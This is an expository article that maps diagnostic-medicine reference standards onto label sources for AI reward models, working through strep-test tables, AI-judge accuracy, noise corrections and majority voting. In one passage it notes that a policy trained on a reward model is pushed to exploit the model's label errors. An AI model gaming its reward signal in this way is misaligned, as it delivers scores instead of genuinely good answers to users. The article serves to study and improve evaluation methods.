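# Reference standards in diagnostic medicine and how they apply to labels for AI reward models

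## What is a reference standard, and what plays its part in training a reward model?

In diagnostic medicine, a reference standard is the procedure a study uses to decide which patients have a disease. Researchers need one to measure how accurate a new test is, because they can only count the test's mistakes if they have another way to determine the right answers. Similarly, to train a language model to give better answers, AI developers first have to decide which answers are good in many thousands of cases. They do this with votes among raters, expert panels, fixed rules and automatic checks. Medical researchers have long used and criticised the same kinds of procedures, and much of what they found also applies to training language models.

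### One diagnostic study

For example, *Comparative Evaluation of Strep A Throat Swab Culture Results* (Ates, Olt and colleagues, 2026) compares a rapid test for strep throat with a laboratory culture. The study included 389 children who came to an Istanbul hospital with symptoms that suggested infection by group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat. Staff took two swabs from each child. They used one for a rapid antigen test, which gives a result within five minutes. Laboratory technicians spread the other on blood agar and checked for up to three days whether the bacterium grew. Neither the people running the rapid test nor the laboratory staff knew the other group's results.

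The rapid test here is the *index test*, meaning the test under study. The culture is the *reference standard*. Strep infection is the *target condition*, the thing the index test is supposed to detect. The terms are those of Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of this kind. Every child received both tests, so all 389 fit into a two-by-two table:

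| | Culture positive | Culture negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test positive | 94 | 11 | 105 |
| Rapid test negative | 1 | 283 | 284 |
| Total | 95 | 294 | 389 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that the index test catches, here 94 of 95, or about 99%. *Specificity* is the share of actual negatives that it clears, here 283 of 294, or about 96%. Adding the two and subtracting one gives *Youden's J*, here 0.95. A perfect test has a J of 1, and a test that gives a doctor no information has a J of zero. A coin toss has a J of zero because it catches half of the sick and clears half of the healthy. A test that comes out positive for everybody also has a J of zero, because it catches all of the sick but clears none of the healthy.

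These figures depend on more than the test kit. *Role of rapid antigen detection test* compares another rapid strep test with culture in 81 patients. That test caught 31 of 33 culture-positive patients but wrongly flagged 15 of the 48 culture-negative ones, for a specificity of 69% and a J of 0.63. Both the kits and the patients differed, and the two tables alone are not enough to tell which difference mattered more. Bossuyt and colleagues warn generally that sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting, the tests patients have already had, and how a study defines its reference standard.

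The culture can also be wrong. Bossuyt and colleagues define a clinical reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present, and they reserve the term *gold standard* for one that makes no errors. Ates and colleagues suggest, as one possible reason for their 11 false positives, that some children carried bacteria that antibiotics had already killed. Dead bacteria still set off an antigen test, but they do not grow on a plate. If that happened, some of the results counted as false positives came from bacteria that were really there.

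A culture also shows only that the bacterium is present. The target condition is slightly different: a sore throat caused by the bacterium. Some healthy children carry the bacterium in their throats, and if one of them catches a cold, the culture will be positive even though a virus is causing the sore throat. Labels for AI outputs have the same problem, usually in a worse form.

### How developers make a reward model

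A *reward model* is a model trained on labels to score the outputs of an AI system. Developers use its scores to train another model, the *policy*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method.

The developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and have it write two or more responses to each of many prompts. A rater compares the responses. A *preference label* records that the rater judged one of two responses to be better, and the developers fit the reward model to these labels. Then the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose training procedure later models followed, the developers used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another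 31,000 for the reinforcement learning step.

For pairs, the usual way to fit the reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning scores into choices. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training searches for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each label's probability, averaged over all the pairs. Suppose the model puts A ahead by 2 points. If the label also favours A, the penalty is about 0.13. If the label favours B, the penalty is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores back towards each other even if the label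 is wrong, because the procedure has no way to check it.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a given prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores for answers to different prompts are not strictly comparable. When labels mark single answers as correct or incorrect, developers can instead train what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct.

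### Where the labels come from

Preference labels originally came from human raters. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, while a label from an *AI judge*, a language model that developers ask to grade or compare outputs, costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the judge receives a prompt, two responses and some written principles, and picks the response that is better and fits the principles more closely. Developers also give judges rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt, such as whether a response names exactly five artifacts when the user asked for five.

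Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have the reverse. This is plausible for AI labels, since a single model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the rule seems to understate the bias in human labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that raters make under instructions, time pressure and the influence of their culture, and notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If many raters do this, collecting more labels from similar raters will not remove the resulting bias.

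The remaining source is the *verifier*, an automatic check that marks an output right or wrong. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract its final answer and compare it with the correct one, 77, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For computer programs, the check is usually a set of tests that run the code on known inputs. Most training with verifiers needs no reward model, because the verifier's mark goes directly to the policy. Training recipes often combine the sources. For example, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used verifiers for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

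### The correspondence

With both procedures laid out, the parts match up as follows.

| Diagnostic study | In the strep study | In reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 389 children with symptoms | Outputs, or pairs of outputs for the same prompt |
| Target condition | Strep infection | "This answer is correct", or "A is better than B" |
| Reference standard | Throat culture | The labelling procedure |
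| Index test | Rapid antigen test | The reward model |
| Positive result | Positive rapid test | A score above some cut-off, or a higher score for A than for B |
| Sensitivity | Share of culture-positive children the test catches | Share of correct outputs the reward model passes |
| Specificity | Share of culture-negative children the test clears | Share of incorrect outputs the reward model rejects |

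The last two rows need an adjustment for pairs, because it is arbitrary which response is called A. A reward model scores each response separately, so if the names are random, its sensitivity and specificity should be equal. Both can then be replaced by accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model orders as the labels do. Youden's J becomes twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 75% gives a J of only 0.5.

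In one area of medicine the index test is already an AI system, so the right-hand column applies directly. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports a study in Liberia of software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The software flagged 10 of the 11 people who needed referral according to a human reference standard, and cleared 1,183 of the 1,187 others. The sensitivity of 91% is a rough figure because it is based on only eleven people. Such studies are now common enough to have their own reporting checklist. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) is an extended checklist with 18 new or modified items, and it asks researchers, among other things, to describe their datasets.

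The labelling procedure is the row of the table that takes the most care to match, because an AI judge can play either role. It is the reference standard when it supplies the labels for training a reward model, and the index test when researchers compare its verdicts with those of people. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat the judge as an index test and estimate its sensitivity and specificity from a set of answers that people have also graded. They take the human grades as the truth, and assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but much depends on which procedure is used, and they leave that open.

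*Beyond Case Law* (2026) contains a worked case. An AI judge and two of the paper's authors graded a model's answers to legal questions, and the human graders had the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them. In percentages of all answers:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| AI judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The judge's sensitivity is 61.2 out of 72.0, or 85%, and its specificity is 27.1 out of 28.0, or 97%. It was stricter than the people, and sometimes failed answers that were accurate but lacked detail. If a developer used the same judge to label similar answers for training, the judge would become the reference standard. Nearly 12% of its labels would be wrong by the human standard, and most of the wrong ones would be good answers marked as bad.

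How good an AI judge looks also depends on which people it has to agree with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that compared AI judges with medical experts, and finds agreement between 66% and 96%, with a median of 83%. In one study, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one expert is easy when the experts disagree among themselves, so the higher figure probably overstates how good the judge is. A reader who saw only one of the two figures would misjudge how much it depended on the choice of standard.

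### Where medicine and AI training part ways

The Istanbul study used cultures to measure a finished strep kit, and the results did not change the kit. Medicine mostly uses reference standards this way, except when developers train medical AI on diagnoses. AI developers, however, routinely train a reward model on one portion of the labels and then measure it on another portion from the same source. For example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models on two preference datasets and evaluated them on 500 held-out examples from each.

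Testing a reward model on held-out pairs shows whether it has merely memorised its training pairs. It cannot reveal a fault in the labelling procedure, because both sets of labels contain the same fault. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one in one pair out of ten, a reward model that copied this habit perfectly would score 100% on the held-out pairs. One that always chose the better answer would score 90%, and a developer comparing the two would discard the more accurate model. An imperfect reference standard in medicine gives a misleading figure for a diagnostic test but leaves the test itself unchanged. A reward model learns from its reference standard, so faulty labels also change what it detects. The policy is then trained to score well on that reward model, which pushes it to exploit any errors.

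### Designs for an imperfect standard

Since no error-free standard exists for most questions of either kind, both fields build the best one they can. The main designs are these:

- In a majority vote, several raters judge each case separately and the most common verdict stands. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the standard way to combine preference labels from several people.
- An expert panel consists of two or more experts who decide each case from several pieces of information.
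- Adjudication adds a further step for cases on which the first raters disagreed, either a discussion or a ruling by another expert.
- A composite reference standard is a fixed rule, set in advance, that combines several imperfect tests into one verdict.
- An outcome check relies on something that happens, such as the patient's later illness or the program's failure when it runs.

Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2009), in *A review of solutions for diagnostic accuracy studies*, sorted the medical remedies for an imperfect or missing reference standard into four groups:

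1. Methods that fill in or adjust for missing results, when some patients never received the reference standard.
2. Methods that correct the accuracy figures for errors in the reference standard.
3. Methods that construct a reference standard from several test results, through a predefined rule, a consensus procedure or a statistical model.
4. Validation studies, which give up on measuring accuracy and examine how the index test's results relate to the patient's history, later events and response to treatment.

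Panels, adjudication and composite standards belong in the third group. A majority vote also fits there because it is a very simple predefined rule. An outcome check is closest to the fourth group, but it can serve as an ordinary reference standard when the outcome settles the question completely, as with the sum of the primes.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) updated the review and counted 51 statistical methods for studies in which some patients are not checked against the reference standard, but only seven for correcting the errors of a known imperfect standard. It also found that clinical researchers made limited use of many of these methods, and suggested that complexity might be one reason. AI developers who check only a sample of their outputs face the same missing-data problem and could use some of those 51 methods.

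Reitsma and colleagues think the first three groups of methods work well when a study departs only slightly from the textbook case. They suggest validation as the alternative when no acceptable reference standard exists, which seems to be true for many preference labels. No test can establish which of two poems is better, so a developer may learn more by checking whether people who received the higher-scoring responses got what they wanted.

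## How far do wrong labels distort what is measured against them?

A wrong label can make a correct result from the index test look like an error, or make an error look correct. Which happens more often depends largely on whether the index test and the reference standard are wrong on the same cases.

### When the errors are independent

Suppose the index test and the reference standard make errors independently of each other. Among sick patients, the index test is then just as likely to miss those the reference standard caught as those the reference standard missed. Among healthy patients, it is just as likely to give a false alarm whether or not the reference standard gave one. In *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, Sherwin (2022) considers this assumption reasonable when the two tests work by different mechanisms.

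In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are sick. The index test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The reference standard has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Reference positive | Of these, index positive | Reference negative | Of these, index negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sick patients | 400 | 360 | 100 | 10 |
| 500 healthy patients | 50 | 5 | 450 | 405 |
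| Total | 450 | 365 | 550 | 415 |

A researcher who trusted the reference standard would report a sensitivity of 365 out of 450, or 81%, and a specificity of 415 out of 550, or 75%. Youden's J would drop from 0.80 to 0.57. Specificity falls mostly because the reference standard missed 100 sick patients. The index test correctly flagged 90 of them, but the researcher would count all 90 as false positives.

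For the general case, let $\pi$ be the prevalence, meaning the share of patients who are sick. Let $Se$ and $Sp$ be the true sensitivity and specificity of the index test, and $Se_R$ and $Sp_R$ those of the reference standard. Then

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{\pi\,Se_R\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)(1-Sp)}{\pi\,Se_R + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)}$$

$$\text{apparent specificity} = \frac{\pi(1-Se_R)(1-Se) + (1-\pi)\,Sp_R\,Sp}{\pi(1-Se_R) + (1-\pi)\,Sp_R}$$

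Apparent sensitivity is a weighted average of $Se$, the chance that a sick patient tests positive, and $1-Sp$, the chance that a healthy patient does. With a useful test, sick patients are more likely to test positive, so including healthy patients in the reference-positive group lowers the average. Apparent specificity falls for the same reason. Apart from chance in small samples, independent errors therefore make a useful test look worse than it is.

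### Rare conditions

How much worse depends on the prevalence. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, for a practice spreading in radiology. A language model extracts labels from radiologists' written reports, and researchers use those labels to test software that reads the images. The simulation had 10,000 cases, and the labels' sensitivity and specificity varied between 90% and 100%.

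Among 10,000 patients with a disease prevalence of 10%, 1,000 are sick and 9,000 are healthy. If the labels catch every sick patient but have a specificity of 90%, they also mark 900 healthy patients as sick. A perfect image model flags only the 1,000 sick patients, so its measured sensitivity is 1,000 out of 1,900, or 53%. (The paper's abstract attaches this figure to a label specificity of 95%, but its results section gives 90%. At 95%, the measured sensitivity would be 69%.) At a prevalence of 90%, labels that miss a tenth of the sick patients but mark every healthy patient correctly cut a perfect model's measured specificity to 53%.

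Chavoshi and colleagues also tested an image model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%. At 10% prevalence, once the labels' specificity fell below 95%, the measured sensitivity was below its true value in all 5,000 random trials. It would have been too low even if the errors of the model and the labels had overlapped in the way most favorable to the model.

Developers who look for rare faults in AI outputs are likely to face the same problem. If 1% of answers are harmful, and the labels mark all of those as harmful but also 5% of the harmless answers, a perfect detector will appear to catch only 17% of harmful answers.

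### The ceiling for preference pairs

For preference pairs, accuracy replaces both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a reward model picks the better response 90% of the time, the labels are right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. The model and the labels are then both right on 72% of pairs and both wrong on 2%. They agree even when both are wrong, because a pair has only one wrong choice, so measured agreement is 74%. The maximum is 80%, because even a perfect reward model would disagree with every wrong label.

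If the reward model has accuracy $a$ and the labels have accuracy $b$, agreement is

$$A = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad 2A-1 = (2a-1)(2b-1).$$

Each bracket in the second form is a Youden's J, so the measured J is the reward model's J times the labels' J, here $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. The label noise also makes improvements look smaller. If the reward model's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, its agreement with the labels rises by only 1.8 points, which a developer could easily miss with a few hundred test pairs.

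### When the errors coincide

It is often wrong to assume that a classifier's errors are independent of the reference's errors. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* warns against this assumption especially when the classifier and the reference draw on the same phenomenon or process. This seems to apply to a reward model and an AI judge, since both are usually language models trained on similar text. Errors can also coincide because the model under test helped produce the labels.

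*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example of how shared errors can inflate measured sensitivity. The index test has a true sensitivity of 80%, a fifth of the patients have typhoid, and the reference standard finds only half of the infections but gives no false positives. If the two tests' errors are independent, the measured sensitivity is the correct 80%. If the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, it rises to 96%. The index test then detects 96 of every 100 infections that the reference standard found, but only 64 of every 100 that it missed. The true sensitivity is still 80%, but the study measures it only on the infections that the reference standard found.

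In the extreme case, the reward model from the previous section copies every label error and scores 100%, though with the labels used here it would be right only 80% of the time. Partial copying is more realistic and can still reverse a ranking. For example, a reward model that is right on 80% of pairs, with half of its errors on pairs whose labels are also wrong, agrees with the labels on 80% of pairs. A model that is right on 90% of pairs, but whose errors are independent of the label errors, agrees on only 74% and so ranks lower. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, found a similar pattern when they simulated comparisons between two medical tests. An imperfect reference standard distorted the estimated difference between the tests fairly little, unless only one test's errors were strongly correlated with the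 reference standard's.

Agreement above the ceiling is a useful warning sign. If the labels are known to be right 80% of the time and a reward model agrees with them on 85% of a large test set, the model must share some of the labels' errors. We can't tell much from this figure about how good the model is, because its true accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

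If a test's error rates are known, simple algebra can undo some of the distortion. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges to estimate the share of a model's answers that are truly correct.

Call that share $\theta$, and let the judge have sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$. The judge passes a fraction $q_1$ of the correct answers and wrongly passes a fraction $1-q_0$ of the incorrect ones, so the share it passes overall is

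$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = \theta(q_0+q_1-1) + (1-q_0)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The denominator is the judge's Youden's J. If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% passes 66% of answers, the corrected estimate of the share of correct answers is $(0.66+0.70-1)/0.60$, or 60%. With 60% correct answers, the judge would rightly pass 54% of all answers and wrongly pass 12%, which add up to the observed 66%.

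The raw pass rate of this judge is too high when fewer than 75% of answers are correct and too low when more are. A model with 30% correct answers would get a raw score of 48%, and one with 90% would get 84%, so a 60-point gap would look like 36 points. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both.

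*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to real data. The paper used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. For pairs of AI reviewers, the raw rate of matching criticisms was about 20%, and the correction changed it by less than one percentage point. The correction mattered more for pairs with at least one human reviewer, whose raw rates were only 5% to 8%. By the formula, a raw 5% becomes about 2%, because more than half of the apparent matches would be false alarms.

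The same approach can recover the sensitivity and specificity of an index test. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, reanalysed a study that compared a cell test for precancerous anal lesions with biopsy. When biopsy was treated as error-free, the cell test had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 89%. The corrected figures were 89% and 96%, assuming that biopsy had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91% and that the two tests' errors were independent.

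The accuracy of these results depends on the assumed error rates. In a worked example, Sherwin starts from an apparent sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 80%. If the reference standard has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the corrected values are 91% and 86%. If it instead has 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the same data give a corrected sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 100%.

### What calibration data the correction needs

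Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a *calibration set* of human-graded answers, so the correction recovers what human graders would have said, including their mistakes. Some other statistical methods estimate error rates without any trusted labels, using the pattern of agreement among several raters.

The uncertainty of the result has three sources. If the judge alone grades $n$ answers, and the calibration set contains $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect answers, the variance of the estimate is approximately

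$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

Judge verdicts are cheap, so a developer can make $n$ very large and the first term almost vanishes. Only more human grades can reduce the other two terms. For the judge above, with 60% correct answers, 200 human grades split evenly give a 95% confidence interval about 17 points wide. Lee and colleagues mention an example in which about 200 grades bring the interval under 10 points, but that example is favourable. Its judge passes 30% of answers and has a specificity of 70%, so the estimated share of correct answers is zero and the interval can only extend upward.

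They tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. They used a random tenth of the votes for calibration and treated the rest as the truth. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

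With intervals that wide, a developer might do better to ignore the judge and average the human grades. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when this is so. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition implies that both must exceed about 85% for the corrected judge to be more precise than the human grades alone, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

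Other methods use the same data more efficiently. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with *prediction-powered inference*. This method measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the human one on the calibration set, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on everything else. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's grades less weight when they are less informative. If the judge's grades are uninformative, the estimate is just the average of the human grades.

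In simulations with judges that had 60% sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. Chen and colleagues then used human votes on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and a tenth of them for calibration. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which rules out little, while those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. The uncorrected win rates were also unreliable, because in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, their intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits.

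Prediction-powered inference needs a calibration set that resembles the new data. Suppose a developer calibrates the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on old answers, of which 30% were correct. The judge passes 48% of them, 18 points too many. On new answers, of which 60% are correct, it passes 66%, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 18 points and estimates 48%. Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer, 60%, because it relies only on the judge's error rates, which have not changed. PPI++ therefore seems the better choice when people grade a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, and Rogan-Gladen has the advantage when a developer reuses an old calibration set and has good reason to think the error rates still hold.

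### When the correction fails

That last condition is hard to guarantee. An answer's length or style can influence a judge, so the judge's error rates may differ between models. If only the specificity is wrong, the error in the corrected share is $(1-\theta)$ times the error in specificity, divided by J. If 60% of answers are correct, overstating the specificity by 5 points adds about 3 points to the estimate when J is 0.6 and 20 points when J is 0.1.

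*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows both problems occurring together. The study compares two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
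|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the result with a shared calibration set made it much worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the interval did not show this. PPI++ identified the right winner but greatly overstated its lead.

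Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. In biology this check would have revealed the problem. In mathematics the J values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that chance could explain. The models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that sharing a calibration set is safe.

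Correcting an index test's sensitivity for errors in the reference standard can give a wrong result even when the error rates used are exactly right. When the prevalence is below 10% or above 90%, the formula may divide by a number close to zero. In one simulation by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues with a prevalence of 1%, the average corrected sensitivity was above five trillion, although sensitivity cannot exceed 1. They also found that the correction fails when the index test's errors are correlated with the reference standard's, unless the correlation is very small.

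For preference pairs, for example, solving the agreement formula for the reward model's accuracy gives $a = (A+b-1)/(2b-1)$, which correctly turns 74% agreement back into 90% accuracy. For the reward model that copied every label error, the same formula turns 100% agreement into 133% accuracy, which is obviously impossible. If a model copies only some of the errors, the result can be believable but still too high.

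Even when the correction works, it fixes only the overall pass rate and leaves the individual labels unchanged. In the example with a 66% pass rate, the judge wrongly passed 12% of all answers and wrongly failed another 6%. The formula gives the correct pass rate of 60%, but it does not show which 18% of the verdicts are wrong, so a reward model trained on those verdicts would learn from the errors too.

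## What does a majority vote of raters get right, and what does it miss?

The simplest way to get better individual labels is a majority vote among several raters. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed papers that introduced text datasets and found that majority voting was the most common way of settling labels, used for 34% of the labelling datasets. For another 46%, the papers did not clearly report how the final labels were chosen. Voting works well against mistakes that raters make independently, but not against mistakes that most of them share. It also treats every disagreement as someone's mistake, which is often wrong for preference labels.

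### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three raters each pick the better of two responses 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability $0.75^3$, or 42%, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25$, also 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With five raters, the majority is right 90% of the time. More generally, the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if raters are independent and each is better than chance, the accuracy of the majority approaches 100% as the number of raters grows.

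If the same pairs tend to mislead all the raters, each rater might be right 85% of the time on four fifths of the pairs but only 35% of the time on the remaining fifth, perhaps because the worse response in those pairs is longer and sounds more confident. Each rater's overall accuracy would still be 75%.

| Raters | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
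| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 83% |
| 9 | 95% | 83% |
| 101 | 100% | 80% |

With the blind spot, accuracy peaks at 83% and then falls slowly towards 80% as more raters are added. Extra raters make the majority more likely to be right on the easy pairs but more likely to be wrong on the hard ones. With 101 raters, nearly all the remaining errors are on the hard pairs, where about 65% of the raters choose the worse response. A developer who saw a 65% majority in a panel that large would probably take it as good evidence that the chosen response was better.

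When raters mark single answers as correct or incorrect, a majority vote recovers the true label only if the raters are right more often than not on both correct and incorrect answers, as Zhang and Martinez (2025) point out in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Suppose three AI judges each pass 95% of correct answers but reject only 40% of incorrect ones. Even if their errors are independent, their majority passes 99% of correct answers but rejects only 35% of incorrect ones. Judges like these seem to be common. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in AI judges, which recognise correct outputs well but tend to accept incorrect ones.

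### More raters or better evidence

Kellerhuis, Jenniskens, Schuit and colleagues (2025) studied a related question for medical expert panels in *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels*. They simulated 1,944 scenarios, each 1,000 times. In every scenario, a panel of two, three or ten simulated experts estimated each patient's probability of disease from the results of four imperfect tests. The simulation combined their estimates, applied a cut-off to get a yes-or-no diagnosis, and used that diagnosis to measure the accuracy of a fifth test.

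The number of experts made no difference on average. With two, three or ten, the typical error was about 8 percentage points for the fifth test's sensitivity and 6 for its specificity. The quality of the four tests mattered much more. When each had a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, a fifth test with a true sensitivity of 80% had an estimated sensitivity between 49% and 73%, depending on the scenario. When the four tests each had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the range was 60% to 77%.

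This result is partly built into the simulation. All the experts saw the same four test results and drew the correct conclusion from them, apart from some random and systematic differences. The eight extra experts in a panel of ten had no information that the first two lacked. Real experts may know different things, in which case a larger panel could help more. Still, many AI labelling projects resemble the simulation, because all the raters see the same prompt and two responses. If a response cites a court case that doesn't exist, five raters who have no time to look it up will probably do little better than one. The money for the other four might be better spent giving one rater access to a legal database.

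Zhang and Martinez asked seven small open-weight models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, with and without a reference answer in the prompt. On the harder part of the benchmark, all seven had a Youden's J above zero with the reference answer and at or below zero without it. Their verdicts without the reference answer were therefore uninformative or worse, and a majority vote among them would not have helped.

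### Nine AI judges, about two votes

A developer can try to make AI judges' errors independent by using models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. In the main experiment, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

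To measure how far the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges, and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.39)$, or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. In the blind-spot example above, the correlation is 0.21, so nine raters would be equivalent to 3.3 votes. These figures describe how much the share of wrong votes varies from item to item, and do not translate directly into accuracy.

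Kohli measured the accuracy separately:

| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main experiment) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the better of two explanations) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better of two responses) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

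RewardBench is the closest of the four to preference labelling, and on it the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. The comparison with the best single judge somewhat favours that judge, because Kohli picked it using the same items used in the comparison, and a developer would need trusted labels to find it. Kohli notes that an earlier study, which reported that panels of AI judges beat single ones, compared the panels with the average judge.

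Unanimous answers were also less reliable than they might seem. In the main experiment, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9% of those. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

Using judges from different companies hardly lowered the correlation, which averaged 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Newer models have replaced most of these judges, so the correlation may have changed. Developers can calculate it for their own panel from a few hundred trusted labels, since Kohli found that the estimate stabilizes at about 200 items.

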